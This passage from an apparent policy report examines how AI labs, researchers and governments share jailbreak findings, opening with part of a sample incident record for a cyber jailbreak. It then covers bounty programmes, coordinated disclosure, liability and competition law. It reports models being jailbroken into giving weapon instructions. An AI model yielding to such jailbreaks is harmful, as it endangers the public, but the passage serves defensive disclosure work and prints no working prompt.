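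| Baseline and judge | No successes on either model without the template; people agreed with the automated judge on 46 of 50 answers from each model |
| Harm area | Cyberattacks; not tested on other subjects |
| Severity | CJS-2 on the draft scale; axis scores and comparison tools attached |
| First and last sighting | 5 October and 28 November 2026, in 14 accounts; the first search, on 4 November, covered 30 days of logs |
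| Source and confidence | Sender's own traffic; high confidence that it works, low confidence that it is unrelated to older families; not known to be public |
| Known mitigations | Retrained classifier, 9 November: successes on Model A fell to 2 of 400, with an extra 0.02% of harmless requests blocked |
| Handling restrictions | This record: TLP:AMBER+STRICT. Full template: TLP:RED, on request, for testing and training safeguards only; delete by 1 June 2027 |

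The first sighting is from the oldest day in the sender's logs, so the jailbreak may have been in use earlier. A recipient with logs that go back further should search them for earlier uses.

Suppose another lab tries the template once on each of the same 40 requests, using its own model, and succeeds seven times, a success rate of 17.5%. This is almost the same as the 18% rate per attempt on Model A, though the lab's figure is less certain because it comes from only 40 attempts. Comparing the lab's 17.5% with the share of requests that the jailbreak broke on Model A, 18 out of 40 (45%), could make the lab's model seem much safer than Model A.

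## How labs, researchers and governments exchange jailbreak findings

Even a complete record of a jailbreak helps others only if its owner has somewhere to send it and is legally free to share it. That depends heavily on who found the jailbreak. The largest American AI companies have a private channel for telling each other about jailbreaks, but an outside researcher who finds one may have no safe way to report it.

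### What the large labs tell each other

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that later proposed a common severity rating, runs the private channel. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, all its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about dangers specific to the most advanced models. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the agreement had already helped members alert researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaking vulnerabilities and when OpenAI published threat reports.

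The agreement covers vulnerabilities (including jailbreaks), threats such as the people attacking a model, and dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses for the shared information. For example, recipients may improve their safeguards, test their own models or create synthetic training data to fix a known safety gap. The Traffic Light Protocol sets no such limits on use.

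Because the agreement is voluntary, a member that finds a jailbreak affecting a competitor can choose not to share it. No Chinese developer is a member, and neither is SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), whose Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to jailbreak in FAR.AI's test. The Forum also limits sharing to serious risks to national security and public safety, so a template for making fake intimate images, like those the Storm-2139 network sold, would probably fall outside the agreement.

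In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and had used the agreement to develop test data for requests that could be either harmful or legitimate. In May, the Forum said that sharing had led to concrete safety improvements. It gave no figures in either account, so outsiders can't tell whether members warn each other about every serious jailbreak or exchange a few old collections a year. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much members use the channel. Attackers would learn very little from the number of jailbreaks shared or the typical delay before sharing.

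Members of the Frontier Model Forum may share most readily when they all stand to lose money. *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real* cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to combat distillation by Chinese companies. Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, directly threatens all three companies' businesses. A company doesn't have the same reason to act on a jailbreak that works only on a competitor's model.

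### What an outside researcher can report

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete way for outsiders to report a jailbreak. Both ran bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but they admitted only selected researchers, who had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The companies graded submissions by criteria that the researchers couldn't see. Anthropic's terms prohibited participants from discussing a jailbreak without the company's express consent, even after the company had fixed it.

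These terms are a particular problem when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. A researcher who reports one to the first company under an NDA may have no clear right to warn the others. Some researchers refuse to sign and post their findings on social media instead, where attackers can use them before anyone has fixed the weakness.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes, though SpaceXAI told people to report them by email. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent the reporting address a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

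Google argues that a disclosure programme is unsuitable because fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and relies instead on reporting buttons in its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons, they could label an answer as unsafe but had nowhere to describe the method that produced it, and nobody acknowledged the report.

Google has a point about jailbreaks that exploit a basic weakness in the safeguards, but retraining a classifier can stop many others within days. Even when a fix will take months, the company needs to know which method to defend against, and a button that records only the answer doesn't capture the method.

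Anthropic's HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can submit a finding without signing an NDA, tell other affected companies and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay for findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic made it open because of outside pressure after the US government's export controls on Fable 5. Their reason is that the company kept its programme for biological weapons jailbreaks closed.

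Part of the reason may be that software owners can patch a flaw that a jailbroken model has found, while a new pathogen has no equivalent fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping full prompts and harmful answers confidential. Researchers could describe their findings publicly in general terms once the company had fixed the problem or a set period had passed, and could tell governments and other affected labs sooner.

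Even with a common severity scale, companies would grade reports about their own products, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include each such case in published statistics.

### Safe harbour

Looking for jailbreaks usually breaks a provider's rules, since the researcher has to ask for harmful answers. Providers can offer safe harbour, a promise not to punish research done in good faith. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), which introduces a paper by 34 experts, offers legal wording that developers can adopt. On the same project's website, *Third-Party AI Evaluation* sets out what researchers should do in return. They must avoid harming real users or systems, protect privacy, stay within the agreed scope,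 and give the provider a chance to fix a flaw before they publish it.

A company that offers safe harbour can promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts, but it can't exempt them from criminal law or stop another company from suing them. Its automated systems may also ban researchers before anyone realises they meant no harm. Registering research accounts in advance would help, but an attacker could register too, so the provider would still have to monitor those accounts.

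### Coordinated disclosure

Software companies and security researchers had a similar conflict decades ago. Researchers wanted to publish flaws, partly to force companies to fix them, and companies wanted to keep them secret. They eventually settled on coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately and waits for a limited period, called an embargo, before publishing. This gives the company time to prepare a fix and, because the flaw will be published, a reason to hurry.

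CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has coordinated such disclosures since 1988. When a researcher reports a flaw, CERT/CC contacts every affected company and helps them agree on timing. It publishes an advisory once fixes are available, and no company can keep the flaw secret indefinitely.

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) argued for applying coordinated disclosure to AI. In July 2026, Longpre and colleagues from six American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool that connects AI reports to CERT/CC's existing system. They designed it because a person who found a flaw in several models had to fill out a separate form for each company, and the companies rarely shared reports with one another. MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) traces the project to earlier work on legal protection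 for researchers and trials with hundreds of red-teamers at the DEF CON hacking conference.

A FLARE-AI user can send a report to VINCE, CERT/CC's coordination platform. According to CMU, specialists from CERT/CC and the institute's AI security team review the report and, if they think it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and companies that build on their models. They can also issue a CVE number, although many jailbreaks may not qualify as software flaws.

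CERT/CC provides a place to send a report, but it can't force an AI company to answer. Its usual threat to publish is also weaker when a jailbreak reveals weapon instructions, because the company knows a responsible centre won't publish a working prompt. CERT/CC could still publish the date of the report, the models affected and whether the company replied, which would put some pressure on the company without helping attackers.

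### What governments receive and what they hold back

The US executive order of 2 June 2026 created a clearinghouse mainly for flaws in ordinary software. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, the Treasury will run it with the National Security Agency and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, to coordinate searches for flaws and the distribution of patches. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can take part voluntarily. CBCF's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) reports that the order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as intended beneficiaries of the expanded cybersecurity tools.

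If a jailbroken model finds a flaw in a hospital's software, the clearinghouse could help the hospital install a patch, but other AI companies would need to hear about the jailbreak through another channel.

Anthropic has promised to take part in the clearinghouse and, separately, to notify "appropriate government counterparts" of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. It will let the government test the safeguards it builds in response and read its threat reports before publication. These commitments go further than the executive order on jailbreaks, but Anthropic sets no deadline for notification and decides for itself which jailbreaks are significant. It could make the promise more precise by using the draft severity scale, for example by notifying the government of every jailbreak rated CJS-3 or higher within 48 hours.

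Governments also have information that companies need, much of it secret. An intelligence agency may know that a particular group is trying to obtain a pathogen, which would help a provider decide what to look for in its traffic. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, calls for an AI threat fusion centre, where the government and AI companies would exchange such information routinely. She describes the response to the Fable 5 jailbreak as a "pickup game" in which the two sides made up rules as they went. She expects biology to be harder than hacking, because attacks are rare and no channel between government and industry exists yet.

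### Who reports, grades, hears and pays

The proposed institutions would differ most in who does the grading. The table includes the Forum for comparison.

| Institution | Who reports | Who grades | Who is told | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum (existing) | Member companies | Probably each company for itself | Member companies | Industry |
| Clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC, proposed by Barton-Cooper and Gleave | Users and outside researchers | The clearinghouse, with outside specialists | All affected labs and relevant government bodies at once, the public later | Labs pay for bounties |
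| FLARE-AI, when used with CERT/CC | Anyone who finds a flaw | CERT/CC and the institute's AI security team decide whether to act | Affected developers and companies that use their models | Mainly government, through CERT/CC |
| Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) | Organisations that have had an incident or near miss | Reviewers under independent governance | Affected organisations, then everyone through published guidance | Not covered by the draft principles |
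| AI threat fusion centre | AI companies and government agencies | Probably analysts from both | Probably people with security clearance | Probably government |
| Sector information-sharing centre | Member companies | The centre's analysts or its members | Members, and sometimes government | Usually members, through fees |

SAFE comes from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations led by the chip company NVIDIA. Muncaster reports that the alliance published its plans in August 2026 and invited others to help write the rules. The alliance wants to collect near misses as well as successful attacks. For jailbreaks, this could include an attempt that got past a model's training before a classifier stopped it. Companies seldom make such attempts public. Under the draft principles, no single company could control the findings.

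Sector centres already exist in industries such as banking and energy. Meserole (2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*) told Congress that building on such channels would be faster and more effective than starting new institutions. He directs the Frontier Model Forum, so he has an interest in the existing arrangements, but he is probably right that companies share more with people they already trust.

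However, the existing channels between companies don't help independent researchers. A clearinghouse could receive researchers' reports and pass them to the Forum, whose members already have a secure way to discuss them. Non-members would need separate warnings. A fusion centre would instead handle government secrets, which only the government that holds them can decide to share.

Members of any of these bodies might share less if their reports automatically triggered legal duties. If every early warning started an official investigation, a company would probably wait until it was certain before reporting. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes voluntary sharing from incident reporting, which a law may require after a serious event. Serious incidents still need mandatory reports, so the two channels need separate rules.

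### Competition law

Competition law restricts what rival companies may agree on or tell each other. A jailbreak prompt has little to do with prices, but some other information covered by the Forum's agreement is more sensitive. If a company warns its rivals that an unreleased model can help design a pathogen, it also tells them how capable the model is. Companies could also create legal problems if they used a shared list of banned users to refuse the same customers.

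The Forum's remedy is a narrow agreement with a fixed list of uses, and a system that lawyers designed. These have let six very large companies exchange jailbreaks. But more than a year after the companies signed, Meserole was still asking for clear guidance on what competition and export-control law allow them to share. Smaller developers would need that guidance even more because they have fewer lawyers.

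### The 2015 information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits, including claims under competition law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with each other or with the US government. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, notes that regulators can't use what a company shares with the government under the act against that company, and that the public can't obtain it through freedom-of-information requests.

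Congress has let the act lapse twice, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026 (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). The latest short extension ends on 11 December 2026. The House of Representatives put a ten-year renewal in its version of the annual defence bill, but the Senate did not (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, won't support a long renewal unless it includes protections for free speech.

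The lapses were a rough test of how much sharing depends on the law. Data Protection Report's *CISA 2015 is reauthorized until January 2026* (2025) notes that companies kept sharing during the first one, although they had to reassess their legal risks. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies exchange threat intelligence. He told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he hadn't seen "too much change" without a long-term renewal, but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged other organisations from starting to share or sharing more. By contrast, CSC 2.0's *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (2026) says that weaker liability protection and lapsed contracts strained trust between companies and the government.

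These accounts suggest that legal protection matters most to newcomers. Established members can rely on working relationships and past experience, and during a short lapse they could also expect Congress to restore the law. Very few companies have experience sharing jailbreaks, so legal uncertainty could hold them back more than it does the Alliance's members.

Even if the act were renewed permanently, it would be unclear whether it covers some jailbreaks, because it predates generative AI. A jailbreak that makes a model attack a network fits the definition of a cyber threat fairly well. One that extracts instructions for making a nerve agent doesn't threaten any computer, so the act may not protect a company that shares it. Daniel believes the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need, but he favours a medium-term renewal while Congress updates them. Experts told the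 US Government Accountability Office in 2026 that uncertainty about liability was a key reason companies were reluctant to share information about AI tools, according to Bureaucracy Times.

### Records that could appear in court

A company may also avoid learning about jailbreaks to limit its legal liability. If it records a report and someone later uses that jailbreak to cause harm, the victims' lawyers can show that the company knew of the danger. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned of this in 2024, and suggest that it may partly explain why some reports go unanswered.

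One remedy is to limit companies' liability. In April 2026, OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444, a bill that would have limited liability for mass harm traceable to advanced AI. It withdrew its support after public criticism, and Anthropic opposed the bill from the start. Such a law would reduce the legal risk of keeping records, but it would also give companies less reason to fix the jailbreaks they record.

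A narrower rule could protect the act of sharing but leave the company responsible for how it responded to the jailbreak. The 2015 act does roughly this for cyber threats. A rule like this would encourage a company to warn others, but it wouldn't remove the original worry, because a plaintiff could still ask when the company learned of the problem.

An independent clearinghouse would address that worry by keeping its own dated copy of each report, so a company could no longer avoid a record by ignoring the message. The company's best defence in court would then be evidence that it responded quickly. This works only for outside reports, since nobody else has a copy of what a company finds in its own traffic.

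### User privacy

A real jailbreak prompt may contain a user's name, a client's files or details of an illness. Providers can usually remove the request and personal details and share the remaining template, or compare privacy-preserving fingerprints of the kind BinaryShield produces. If the request can't be separated from the method, the provider could write a new example that uses the same method and test that it works before sharing it.

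Information about attackers is harder to anonymise, because an email address or payment detail is useful only if it identifies an account. Sharing it can also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly labels a researcher as an attacker and five others copy the decision, the researcher could lose access to most leading models. Companies should share this information less widely than jailbreak templates, with a confidence level and an expiry date, and each recipient should look for its own evidence before closing an account.

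### Reputation and free riding

Companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, so admitting to a universal jailbreak is embarrassing. Confidential sharing reduces the embarrassment but leaves the public uninformed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose publishing the number of jailbreaks for each model, their severity and how long they took to fix.

Comparing companies by raw report counts could be unfair. If one company pays researchers well and receives 40 serious reports, while another has no reporting channel and receives two, the first would look much worse even if its model were safer. Time to fix is a fairer measure, though a company could improve its average by fixing easy cases first. Publishing the number of reports still open after 90 days would make that harder to hide.

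Free riding is a problem even when sharing carries no embarrassment. Suppose each of six companies finds one jailbreak a month. Writing a good record takes two days of work, and each record saves every other company one day:

| What a company does | Days saved by others' records | Days spent | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares, like everyone else | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Shares nothing, while the other five share | 5 | 0 | 5 |
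| Shares nothing and loses access | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A company gains most by using other companies' findings without sharing its own, but if all six do this, none of them gains anything. Excluding companies that don't contribute makes sharing the better choice. The Cyber Threat Alliance similarly requires its members to contribute. However, members could meet a strict quota by sending old public prompts, which would add to the low-value noise that the Forum warns about. A quota would work better if it counted only records that another member has reproduced and didn't already have.

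A clearinghouse that warned only the labs that paid for it would leave users of other models exposed, but labs would have little reason to pay if it gave everyone the same service. It could warn every affected developer for free and reserve extra services for those that contribute. These might include shared datasets for training classifiers, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest a clearinghouse could host.

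### Foreign rivals

All six members of the Forum are American, but a universal jailbreak may work equally well on a Chinese or European model. American companies have reasons to be careful about sharing findings with Chinese developers, some of whom they accuse of distillation. A working jailbreak could help a rival extract answers that a model would normally refuse to give. Export controls also add legal uncertainty.

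An American lab loses little by telling a Chinese developer that a template on Reddit works on the developer's model. But if a jailbreak is secret and still works on several American models, the lab would probably want to wait until those models were fixed before sharing it.

Independent researchers can sometimes warn foreign developers more easily than labs can. Anthropic's open programme lets a researcher report a jailbreak to any other affected company, wherever it is based. An NDA that forbids this removes one of the few ways for findings to pass between developers in rival countries. Researchers would still have to follow export-control law, so they need the same legal guidance that Meserole requested for companies.

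### Developers of open-weight models

Coordinated disclosure assumes that publishing a jailbreak is reasonably safe once companies have released a fix. This does not hold for open-weight models, because copies already downloaded remain just as vulnerable however long the embargo lasts.

The draft principles for SAFE apply equally to open and closed systems, and SAFE might publish detection rules and tests that anyone could use. These would help companies that host an open model for customers, because those companies can put a new filter in front of it. A clearinghouse should therefore warn hosting companies as well as the developer. Filters don't stop someone who runs the model at home and chooses not to install them.

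The developer can still use a report to train and test the next version. For a dangerous jailbreak of an open model, the clearinghouse could give the developer and hosts the full details and publish only a general description, even after the embargo ends.
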